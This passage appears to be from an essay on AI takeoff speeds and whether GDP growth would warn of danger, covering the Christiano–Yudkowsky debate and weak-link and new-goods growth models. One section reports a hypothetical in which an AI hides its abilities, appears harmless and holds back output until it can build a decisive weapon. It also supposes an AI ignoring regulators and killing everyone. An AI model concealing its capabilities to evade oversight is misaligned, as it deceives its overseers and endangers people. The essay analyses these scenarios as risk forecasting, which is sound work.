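A harder objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be disastrous, so some of the useful ways should come first and raise growth. Kokotajlo answered that a few useful systems would not be enough to speed up world growth. AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and by then it might well have automated the tasks needed for at least one kind of takeover.

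The 30% figure was only an illustration, but a reasonable one. The equations behind Erdil and Besiroglu's automation example imply that making 30% of tasks almost free would roughly double output. If the doubling took ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, enough to raise it from 3% to above Kokotajlo's 9% threshold. If it took thirty years, it would add only 2.3 points.

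The disagreement is largely about which tasks make up the first 30%. If they include programming, hacking, persuasion and planning, dangerous abilities could come before fast growth. If they are mostly driving, cleaning and routine office work, growth would probably come first.

In a later review published with the forum version of his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo wrote that he still stood by the essay and that most of the risk from AI comes from scenarios in which the point of no return comes before growth speeds up. He added that Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so that companies could deploy each system and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better systems existed.

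Software can reach millions of users in days, which weakens the argument from delays. However, firms usually take longer to reorganise around a product than to get it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt note that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer required changes so costly that output could fall at first.

### Ordinary growth until a sudden end

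Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds a more extreme view. When he and Christiano debated takeoff in September 2021, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. In that scenario, growth would give no warning.

Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes several reasons for this view. Regulators might keep useful systems off the market until an AI was powerful enough to ignore them. AI systems might also hide their abilities. For example, if an AI with an IQ of 200 needed an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, and its IQ doubled every six months, its best plan would be to appear harmless for a year. It would hold back its most valuable work until then, so growth would be lower than its abilities would allow.

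Yudkowsky also expects AI's abilities themselves to jump. He compares AI to a nuclear reactor, in which neutrons trigger the release of more neutrons. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, almost none are left after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, the number grows about 22,000-fold in the same time. A tiny improvement in design can therefore turn a useless pile of uranium into a working reactor. He thinks AI that improves itself could have a similar threshold, and that systems just below it would have little effect on the economy.

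His other main example is evolution. Chimpanzees have much the same kind of brain as humans but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. By analogy, an AI system with 95% of the necessary technology might produce far less than 95% of the output.

Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to use technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements early. He also expected AI to overtake human researchers when the two were working at about the same pace. If an AI could eventually improve itself enormously within a day, an earlier one should have been able to do it within a month, and that earlier system would already have transformed the world.

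He described AI progress with doubling times of 12, 6 and then 3 months. These three doublings take 21 months, and if each later one took half as long as the last, even an endless series would fit into two years. So progress can be smooth and still leave the economy very little time to respond. For growth to give much warning, firms would need to profit from AI on a large scale before this final acceleration, or adopt new systems within months of their release, both of which Christiano expected.

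Christiano also expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars in AI by then, which would make it hard for any one project to pull far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from outside the main stream of investment, as the first aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor did. The two also disagreed about regulation. Christiano thought some countries would block new factories and robots, but that the whole world was unlikely to.

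Neither treated his view as certain. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano also said that if takeoff was fast, AI companies would probably make up only about 1% of the economy at the time, which is similar to the cases that worry Kokotajlo.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet but didn't settle the terms that night. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and suggested betting on that. He pointed out that Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when the world ended. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

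### Evidence that would count against this view

Sustained growth of 10% a year, caused by AI while people could still correct or shut down the systems, would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's version. It would be weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's, because whether a point of no return has passed depends on what people could still achieve if they tried, which nobody can directly observe. Historians can argue about whether the Aztecs had passed theirs in 1519 or only in 1521, and people living through a gradual loss of influence might disagree even more.

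Evidence about the mechanisms could come sooner. The case for an early point of no return would be weaker if firms began to reorganise around new AI systems within months, if the most capable systems were cheap from the start, or if AI took over a large share of ordinary work while remaining poor at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. The case would be stronger if there were secret systems much more capable than any on the market.

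Ordinary growth supports neither side by itself. Kokotajlo pointed out in a later comment that if human-level AI were to arrive in 2030, then on Christiano's view we should expect world output to double between 2025 and 2028 and again during 2029. An economy growing by 2.5% a year, the OECD's forecast for the United States in 2026, expands by only about 10% in four years. This could mean either that human-level AI will come later than 2030 or that it will come without the earlier doubling. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra mostly came to think that AI was less likely to arrive soon, while he mostly came to think that a slow takeoff was less likely.

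## Why mainstream growth models expect bottlenecks to limit growth

Many economists think growth will stay ordinary because, although AI makes some kinds of work much cheaper, most of the cost of running an economy lies elsewhere and holds total output back. If they are right, GDP remains informative, and it will show a moderate effect because AI's effect on production will be moderate. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the gap between AI researchers' and economists' forecasts to this idea of "weak links", tasks that stay scarce and limit everything else.

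### Small savings on a few tasks

The simplest version of the argument uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If technology makes a task slightly cheaper, then

rise in aggregate productivity ≈ task's share of total costs × percentage saving on the task

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of all costs and new software makes it 10% cheaper. If the economy does the same amount of bookkeeping, it frees 0.2% of its labour and equipment to make other things, which raises total output by about 0.2%. The gain is about the same whatever those things are, because in competitive markets an extra hour of work is worth about the same wherever people put it. The software's capabilities affect output only through this saving.

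Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. He first circulated the paper in 2024. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. Two experiments, one with people writing documents and one with customer-service staff, suggested an average saving of 27% on labour. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of such tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 14.4%. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over the whole decade is then

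4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

This is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. By comparison, TFP in American private business has grown by about 1.2% a year since 1950, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft paper by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). Acemoglu thought 0.66% might be too high because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks, so he lowered the figure to about 0.5% to allow for harder ones.

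One criticism is that Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, because a task's share of costs changes as the task gets cheaper. If a task makes up 20% of costs and becomes free, the theorem gives a gain of 20%, but the true gain can be more than twice that. Multiplying the task's share by its rise in productivity, instead of by the fall in its cost, overstates the gain. For a tenfold rise in productivity on the same task, this calculation gives a 180% rise in output, but the true rise would be about 34% with fairly strong bottlenecks.

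This problem barely affects Acemoglu's result, because a 14.4% saving is small. A formula that allows for large changes gives about 0.7% with his inputs.

The inputs are much easier to attack. Acemoglu's list of affected tasks dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, and the two experiments used even weaker systems. The share of tasks affected matters most, because even if AI made the same 4.6% of tasks completely free, output would rise by only about 10%. Better AI therefore can't have a large effect in this calculation unless the list gets longer. The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that many other academic economists expect far more from AI than he does.

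Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, roughly ten times his figure. The theorem gives this result if, for example, AI saves 28% of the cost of a quarter of all tasks within ten years. Savings of that size are hard to call absurd in 2026, but the United States would still grow at about 3% a year.

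### When a task becomes free

Analyzing larger savings requires a model of how tasks fit together. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Weak parts often limit production in the same way, though usually less drastically. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses would still need surgeons, nurses and beds to treat its patients.

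Charles Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. In their model, output depends on many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace one task with another. If σ is 0.5 and a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, producers increase their relative use of it by only about 5%. Whenever σ is below 1, a task's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, and no amount of one task can fully make up for a lack of another.

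Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of formula. With σ = 0.5 it takes a simple form:

1/*Y* = *a*₁/*Y*₁ + *a*₂/*Y*₂ + …

Here *Y* is total output, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of each task, and each *a* reflects its task's importance. If AI supplies an unlimited amount of the first task, *a*₁/*Y*₁ shrinks to zero but the other terms remain, so total output stays finite.

In competitive markets, each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of costs, *s*. Removing a task with a share of 20% therefore leaves 80% of the sum, and output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. For other values of σ, the factor is

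(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

This assumes that the people and machines that used to do the task now do nothing. If they move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, those tasks get 1.25 times as many inputs. Output rises by another 25%, for a total gain of about 56%. The general factor becomes

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table gives the gain in output when tasks that make up 20% of costs become free.

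| σ | Freed inputs stay idle | Freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 0% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 95% | 144% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and use the version without movement for their best-known examples. In that version, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%, because software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If cognitive work makes up a third of GDP and AI did all of it for free, output would rise by a little under a fifth.

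The second result depends heavily on what happens to the people AI replaces. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive workers earn half of all wages. If these workers could all take up the remaining jobs, the labour in those jobs would double, and output would rise by about 48% even without any new machines. Over ten years, that would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, compared with less than 2 in the original example. But lawyers and programmers can't all become good electricians within ten years, so the true figure would probably lie between the two.

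The weak-link model also allows explosive growth, provided that AI takes over enough tasks quickly enough. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, AI automates 90% of tasks, σ is 0.5, and the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. By the same formula, output then rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.1², or 100.

### Evidence from spending and income

Bottlenecks of this kind have long affected economies. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity is rising, or too few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This is called Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects teaching, nursing and many other services.

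Suppose people spend half their money on factory goods and half on care, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. Productivity rises by 5% a year in factories and stays the same in care, so overall productivity grows by 2.5% a year at first. After 47 years, factory goods cost a tenth as much relative to care, and their share of spending has fallen from 50% to 24%. Overall productivity now grows by only 1.2% a year, although factory productivity still rises by 5%.

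This is the same weak-link model, expressed in terms of spending shares. Its supporters can trust GDP because the slower growth correctly reflects how little buyers value additional factory goods.

Computers have followed a similar pattern. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income going to the owners of computers and related equipment has fallen to 3%, after rising from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that σ is below 1. They also cite a review that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, while newer studies give 0.4 to 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks.

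This is good evidence about past machines, but it's less clear how far it applies to AI, which might learn to do work such as nursing that a spreadsheet can't do however cheap it becomes.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used similar reasoning to test whether AI and information technology were about to sharply raise growth. He argued that the answer depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs. If replacement is easy, productivity growth should speed up, and capital's share of income should approach 100% as machines replace workers. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the final version he published in 2021, he ran six tests, found productivity growth slowing, and concluded that the singularity would not come before 2100.

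Jones and Tonetti's data allow a rough update of the test on capital's share. In American private business, the share was 35% in 1950, 33% in 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. If it kept rising as fast as it did after 2000, it would reach 100% in about 150 years.

But a trend like this could fail to show that much faster growth is approaching. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth keeps accelerating while capital's share of income stays near 37%. Machines take over more and more tasks, which raises that share, but they also keep getting cheaper, which lowers it.

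### Growth as automation spreads

To find out how fast growth might rise over time, Jones and Tonetti first studied how automation has worked since 1950. In their account, firms give a task to a machine once the machine is as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving at the task and people hardly do. Machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its later TFP growth.

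The weakest part of this work is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti had an OpenAI research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and took over a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. They call the measurement "heroic", with some reason. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the lower limit on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

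They then simulated two future scenarios. In the slower one, machines keep improving as they have across private business. In the faster one, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Both scenarios include the feedback loop between output and research, and in both, research also leads to more automation.

In the slower scenario, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than under steady growth. In the faster scenario, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. In a newer run that Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13%, still less than half the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

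Later growth depends on the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes, and in the faster scenario the equations give infinite incomes before 2060. Jones and Tonetti also tried an intermediate case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

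In the slower scenario, these three futures look the same for about 75 years. Even with perfect GDP figures, people could not tell during that time whether they were heading for near-stagnation or an explosion in growth. So GDP may accurately measure how much AI has helped so far and still be a poor predictor of later growth.

The long-run results are also very sensitive to the strength of the feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti express this strength as a number, Φ, and growth becomes explosive if it exceeds 1. In the intermediate case with a population growing by 1% a year, the eventual growth rate is

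Φ × 1% ÷ (1 − Φ)

Their slower scenario has a Φ of 0.95, which gives growth of 19% a year in the very long run. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and 0.97 would give 32%. No historical data could distinguish these values with any confidence. The forecast of slow growth over the next few decades is more reliable, because the economy approaches its long-run growth rate very gradually.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) also assumed moderate growth when they added AI to a standard model of the climate and the economy in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. They set growth in output per person at about 2.1% a year if AI resembles earlier computing, and at 4.1% in 2100 if it resembles the Industrial Revolution.

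AI could be very dangerous even if economic growth stays moderate. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may make its risks arrive sooner, because damaging one link can break the whole chain. An AI system that is excellent at programming might add little to GDP and still help a criminal hack the financial system. Kokotajlo similarly claims that a disaster may require fewer abilities than an economic boom, though Jones reaches this conclusion from a very different model.

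### If machines can do every task

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives the usual reply from people who expect explosive growth, which is that no human weak link remains if AI and robots can do every task that growth requires. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster scenario, and attributes almost all of the difference to when robots will match a typical person at general physical work. Bayesian Investor expects this by about 2030, while Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later.

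Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. The argument is that AI systems can now apply what they learn on one task to others, so the century of data behind the weak-link model no longer applies. Better robots mostly need more training data, more computing power and fairly ordinary engineering.

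The evidence for this is much stronger for office work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and on other benchmarks of cognitive work, and simply claims that the pattern extends to physical tasks. Two papers on robot dexterity support the claim, but success in a laboratory falls far short of cheap, reliable robots in millions of buildings.

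Bayesian Investor also says that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. This goes too far, because energy, land or minerals could also become bottlenecks, and a low σ would make any of them more restrictive. Bayesian Investor does expect limits on energy after 2030. Energy differs from labour, though, because firms can build power stations much faster than a population can grow.

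Bayesian Investor accepts that some jobs, such as caring for dementia patients, may remain human, but says a business empire like Elon Musk's can grow without them. That may be true, but GDP includes whatever people buy. If people spent most of their new wealth on human carers, teachers and athletes, measured growth could slow down while factories and rockets multiplied. If the owners of AI companies instead reinvested most of the income in more machines, those services would have little weight in GDP and growth could stay high.

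### Assumptions behind the forecasts

Whether automation will be complete matters most in the long run. Past experience gives some support to the sceptics. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans. But this example involves a machine that does only part of a job, so it is weak evidence about a machine that could do all of it.

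The size of the gain depends heavily on how easily tasks substitute for one another, but often more on how many tasks AI takes over. If tasks that make up 90% of costs became free and all workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise tenfold with no substitution and about 27-fold with a σ of 0.3. A tenfold rise over twenty years is growth of about 12% a year.

Growth over the next decade or two depends mostly on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If firms automate 2% of the remaining tasks each year, the human share will take about 150 years to fall to 1%. Reaching 1% by 2030 would require automating about a third of the remaining tasks every year from 2023. Self-driving cars suggest how slow the last steps can be. Robotic cars completed a desert race in 2005, but more than 20 years later, driving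 is still not fully automated. Such delays may become shorter if AI itself does the engineering, which is largely what the two sides disagree about.

The table compares the assumptions and results. Some of the rows are forecasts and others only show what would follow from their assumptions.

| Source | What AI takes over | σ | Growth over about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks become 14.4% cheaper | Hardly matters | Less than 0.07 points a year extra |
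| Aghion and Bunel | More than Acemoglu assumed | Hardly matters | About 0.7 points a year extra |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower scenario | Just under 2% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 0.3 | A little over 2% a year in total |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster scenario | About 4% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 0.3 | Rises from about 6% in 2030 to almost 10% in 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Almost every task needed for growth by about 2030 | Said not to matter | At least 30% a year by 2040 |
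| Erdil and Besiroglu's example | 90% of tasks within ten years | 0.5 | 58% a year |

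## Why real GDP can miss progress when new goods appear

In the weak-link models, slow GDP growth correctly reflects an economy held back by a scarce task. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, thinks measured growth could stay slow even after machines had taken over every task. People might keep inventing new goods and spend most of their money on them while they were still scarce. Output of every older good could then grow enormously with little effect on real GDP. Trammell also makes the more basic claim that real GDP consistently measures prosperity only in a special case that no real economy fits.

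### When growth equals the gain in welfare

Real growth is the average of all goods' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. It matches the gain in welfare exactly if everyone has the same homothetic preferences and these never change. Under homothetic preferences, richer people buy the same mix of goods as poorer people, only more of each. Formally, a function *U* ranks all possible bundles of goods *x* from worse to better, and multiplying every quantity in a bundle by *k* multiplies *U* by *k*:

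*U*(*kx*) = *kU*(*x*)

*U* only ranks bundles, so a doubling of *U* doesn't mean that people are twice as happy.

The proof is short. Shoppers who can't influence prices buy each good until its price is proportional to its marginal utility *U*ᵢ, the rise in *U* from one more unit. Good *i*'s share of spending therefore equals *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ divided by the sum of these products over all goods. By a theorem of Euler's, that sum is *U* itself whenever preferences have the form above. Real growth is then

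*g* = Σ *s*ᵢ*g*ᵢ = (Σ *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*g*ᵢ) ÷ *U*

Since *x*ᵢ*g*ᵢ is the increase in the quantity of good *i*, the sum in brackets is the total increase in *U*, and *g* is the growth rate of *U*.

*U* depends only on what people have now, so the order of events makes no difference. Suppose *U* is the square root of bread times wine, which leads people to spend half their money on each. If the amount of bread doubles and the amount of wine doubles later, real GDP rises by 41% each time, for a total of 100%. The total is the same if wine doubles first.

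### When tastes differ or change with income

Now suppose that one group buys only bread, another buys only wine, and the richer group always has 90% of all income. Bread output doubles while the bread buyers are richer. Then the wine buyers become the richer group, and wine output doubles. Each good has 90% of spending while it grows, so real GDP ends up about 3.5 times as high. If each good's output instead doubles while its buyers are poorer, real GDP rises by only about 15%. In both cases, the economy ends up producing twice as much bread and twice as much wine.

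In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined two versions of American history that are identical down to the atom in 1950 and again in 2025, but in one of them the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. He said that unless everyone has the same unchanging homothetic preferences, some order of events could produce any given growth figure, even with perfect measurement, and he concluded that real GDP is not a quantity.

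His interviewer, Anson Ho, answered that physicists happily use path-dependent quantities. The work needed to move an object, for example, can depend on the route. Ho is right that such quantities are legitimate. But the distance a hiker has walked doesn't show how high she has climbed, and people usually want real GDP to measure the level an economy has reached.

Nobody's preferences are homothetic in practice. Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. People can also have enough of a good. Trammell imagines a Mongol empire where horses are the only good. More horses make life better, but perhaps no number of them would make it as good as a middle-class American's life today. Yet if an index doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, a large enough herd will give the empire a higher figure than modern America.

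### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example begins with an economy that produces only food, and 5% more of it each year. At some point people invent string quartets, and once these are established, their number grows by 1% a year. People's total utility is the sum of what they get from each good, and there is a ceiling on each part:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + (*c* + *c̄*)^(1−*θ*) ÷ (1 − *θ*), with *θ* > 1

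Here *c* is the quantity of the good, *ū* is the ceiling, and *c̄* is a constant that makes the utility of having none equal to zero. *θ* determines how quickly people tire of a good. If *θ* is 2 and people already have plenty of food, doubling the amount of food cuts the value of one more meal to about a quarter. Spending on food then halves relative to spending on music.

Food output grows by about 4% a year relative to quartet output, so this halving takes about 18 years. The table starts in the year when people spend equal amounts on food and quartets.

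| Years later | Food's share of spending | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 18 | 33% | 2.3% |
| 36 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 54 | 11% | 1.4% |

Real GDP growth falls towards 1%, even though people have as much food as they would have had without the invention of quartets, and they have music too. Over the 54 years, real GDP roughly triples, whereas it would have risen 14-fold if nobody had invented quartets.

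Trammell and Jones (2026) get the same result in *When GDP Misleads* when workers can move between farming and music. People are better off from the day of the invention, but real GDP eventually falls further and further behind what it would have been without it.

The example also shows that real GDP depends on the order of events. If the quartets gradually disappear again, real GDP falls, and people return to the life they would have led if quartets had never existed, with the same food. Yet their real GDP is lower than if quartets had never existed.

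The 5% is arguably more misleading than the 1%. In an economy with only one good, food gets 100% of the weight however little anyone wants another meal, so real GDP keeps growing by 5% a year even when people are almost full. Once people can buy something else, the weights reflect how little they value extra food.

### Goods that become free one after another

In the food economy, the output of each good grows at a constant rate. Trammell constructs another economy in which real GDP doesn't accelerate even though the output of every good accelerates without limit.

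The economy has an endless series of goods. Each has its own date on which producers become able to make unlimited amounts of it for nothing, and until then its price equals the time remaining, *i*. A quantity *x* of any good gives utility of 1 − e^(−*x*), which can never exceed 1. Everyone has a constant budget of ¼. With these numbers, people buy each good until its marginal utility, e^(−*x*), equals its price, which gives

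*x* = −ln *i*

People buy nothing that is more than one unit of time from being free, because it is still too expensive. For the goods they do pay for,

growth rate of the quantity = −1 ÷ (*i* ln *i*)

weight in spending = −4*i* ln *i*

These multiply to 4 at every stage of a good's life, so real GDP grows at a constant rate of 4 per unit of time, or 4% a year if the unit is a century. In the table, a weight of 1 is the weight of the average good people pay for.

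| Years until free | Price | Quantity | Growth per year | Weight | Growth × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 10.5% | 0.38 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.9% | 1.39 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 4.3% | 0.92 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 21.7% | 0.18 | 4% |

Output of a good grows by more than 20% a year just before it becomes free, but its price falls much faster, so people spend hardly anything on it. They have shifted their spending to goods that are still scarce.

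Trammell suggests thinking of the goods as books. Anyone can already open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so growth in books would have exploded long ago if people read only old stories, but they buy new books instead.

The exact cancellation depends on the formulas Trammell chose, but he suspects that something similar has happened in history. He tentatively guesses that the constant turnover of goods helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since birth rates fell. This would be an alternative, or an addition, to the theory that growth stayed steady because ideas were getting harder to find. He cites the economist James Bessen, who found that important categories of goods took a growing share of spending as they became more abundant, and then a shrinking one. That is good evidence of turnover, but it doesn't show that the shrinking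 shares offset faster growth in output. When Ho asked how large the rise and fall was, Trammell said he still needed to look into the numbers.

### Countries, years and possible futures

GDP seems to track welfare better than its flaws would lead us to expect. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into one welfare index, which was highly correlated with GDP per person across countries. There were important exceptions. Western Europe's gap with the United States was considerably smaller in welfare than in GDP per person, and the gap for many African and Latin American countries was larger.

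Trammell accepts this record but says we can learn little from it about which future to hope for. He imagines that people invent goods in a fixed order, with the output of each growing more slowly than that of the one before. Food output grows by 5% a year, quartets by 5/2%, haircuts by 5/3%, and so on. If people end up inventing *n* goods, real GDP growth eventually settles at (5/*n*)%. A civilisation with ten goods is better off than one with two, but its real GDP eventually grows by 0.5% a year instead of 2.5%.

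Within any one of these futures, GDP would track living standards well. Countries with higher GDP could afford more of the same goods, people would be worse off in years when bad harvests lowered GDP, and over centuries GDP and living standards would rise together. Statisticians could collect data from the whole world for a hundred years and find nothing wrong, because the problem appears only in comparisons with futures that didn't happen.

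Trammell gives two reasons why more variety should slow growth. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more goods, so each improves more slowly. Producers also learn by making things, and they get less practice with new goods because they make them in small quantities at first. Both reasons are plausible, but many new goods grow faster than old ones, as semiconductors did, and one successful industry on that scale could outweigh both effects.

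He proves that faster growth can go with lower prosperity, but his claim that it often would is a judgement. Calculating a precise correlation between growth and prosperity would require agreed probabilities for every course technology might take, which he doesn't try to supply. He thinks the correlation is weak over periods of 20 years or more, so we should often prefer the slower-growing of two random futures for 2046.

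### Flaws that better surveys could fix

Most criticism of GDP is about missing information. Statisticians observe prices only at intervals, leave out home cooking, and don't know how much people would have paid for a new product above its launch price. Free software is an extreme case of this last problem, and researchers have started to survey people about what it is worth to them. Real GDP could even include improvements in the weather if statisticians knew what people would pay for them. If statisticians had perfect information and everyone shared the same homothetic preferences, real GDP could be a perfect measure of prosperity.

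Without such preferences, even an index built with perfect information would depend on the order of events. Measures built on real GDP, such as productivity, have the same problem, and Trammell counts Jones and Klenow's index among them.

An example in Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) separates the two kinds of flaw. People begin with one good, and its output grows by 2% a year. AI then automates all production and makes a second good possible. The new good launches at a price just above what anyone would pay, so statisticians miss no value when it appears.

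For 14 years, productivity in making both goods grows by 30% a year. People already have enough of the old good, so they put all the extra capacity into the new one, until it makes up 66/67 of their spending. Then productivity in making the new good stops improving, while output of the old good begins to double every year. Because the old good is only 1/67 of spending, real GDP now grows by about 1.5% a year, which is slower than before AI and far below the 100% it would have been without the new good.

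Unlike in the usual version of Baumol's cost disease, the bottleneck in Trammell's argument isn't a task that only people can do, because automation is complete in this economy.

### Pricing output at old prices

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, reached a similar conclusion in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). He was puzzled that American real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960. He guessed that the equivalent of his laptop or smartphone would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all.

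Wentworth used an example with two goods, apples and brass. People start with three units of each, at $1 a unit. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to $0.10, and they buy 15 units of it but still only three apples. Output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices, but rises only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones. Wentworth concluded that real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, because goods that become very cheap lose nearly all their weight. He argued that real GDP's smooth history was therefore no evidence that AI would progress smoothly. Real GDP would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, in his view, because statisticians would value output at the prices that followed the jump.

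This applies best to figures that use one recent year's prices throughout. BEA has used chain-weighting since 1996, as Wentworth acknowledges, though he thinks the long-run picture is much the same. The difference matters more than he suggests. In the brass example, BEA's method gives growth of about 100%. Chain-weighted growth for 1965 uses mid-1960s prices, so later price falls can't erase it. Wentworth himself notes that a boom in one industry raises chain-weighted growth for a few years before falling prices reduce that industry's weight.

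Wentworth also argues that if real GDP tracks the goods that have changed least, its slowdown in recent decades is a fair sign that progress has become narrower. A century or two ago, nearly every major industry was improving quickly. Housing, for example, gained standardised lumber, plywood and indoor plumbing between the 1830s and the 1960s. In the 30 to 40 years before he wrote, progress was mostly in information technology, and builders still used much the same methods as in the second half of the 20th century.

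Wentworth and Trammell disagree about what to use instead. Wentworth considers output at 1960 prices roughly the right guide to how crazy the present would look to someone from 1960, though he doesn't think it measures well-being. He therefore treats output at today's prices as the guide to how crazy the future will look to us.

Trammell replied with a thought experiment in which someone finds a very cheap way to make caviar, and cars that run on it replace ordinary ones. If caviar used to cost $2,000 a kilogram and a car burns a tonne of it a year, each driver adds $2 million a year to output at the old prices, even though streets would look much as they do now. In his 2026 essay, he makes the same objection with the example of an ocean of orange juice.

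The caviar car is an extreme case of the bias that led BEA to stop using fixed prices. Wentworth's measure would also be hard to calculate because, as he points out, nobody knows what a smartphone would have cost in 1960.

### How strong the taste for variety must be

In the discussion of the 2025 essay, Jess Riedel objected that the surprising result came almost entirely from people's preferences rather than from automation. Riedel argued that any technology that made people tire of old goods would have the same effect, so the past should be a reasonable guide to growth after AI. Trammell replied that full automation would probably bring products that people would never otherwise have made, and so change the direction of progress as well as its speed. But he would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the boost to growth from automation, and he added that new goods could make growth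 even faster.

In the food example, real GDP growth sinks to 1% only if the taste for variety is strong enough that *θ* is greater than 1, which means that doubling the quantity of a good more than halves what people will pay for another unit. If *θ* is exactly 1, food's share of spending stays constant. Quartets then reduce the effect of faster food production on real GDP by a fixed proportion, but growth still accelerates if food production does. If *θ* is less than 1, food's share rises, and growth climbs back towards 5%.

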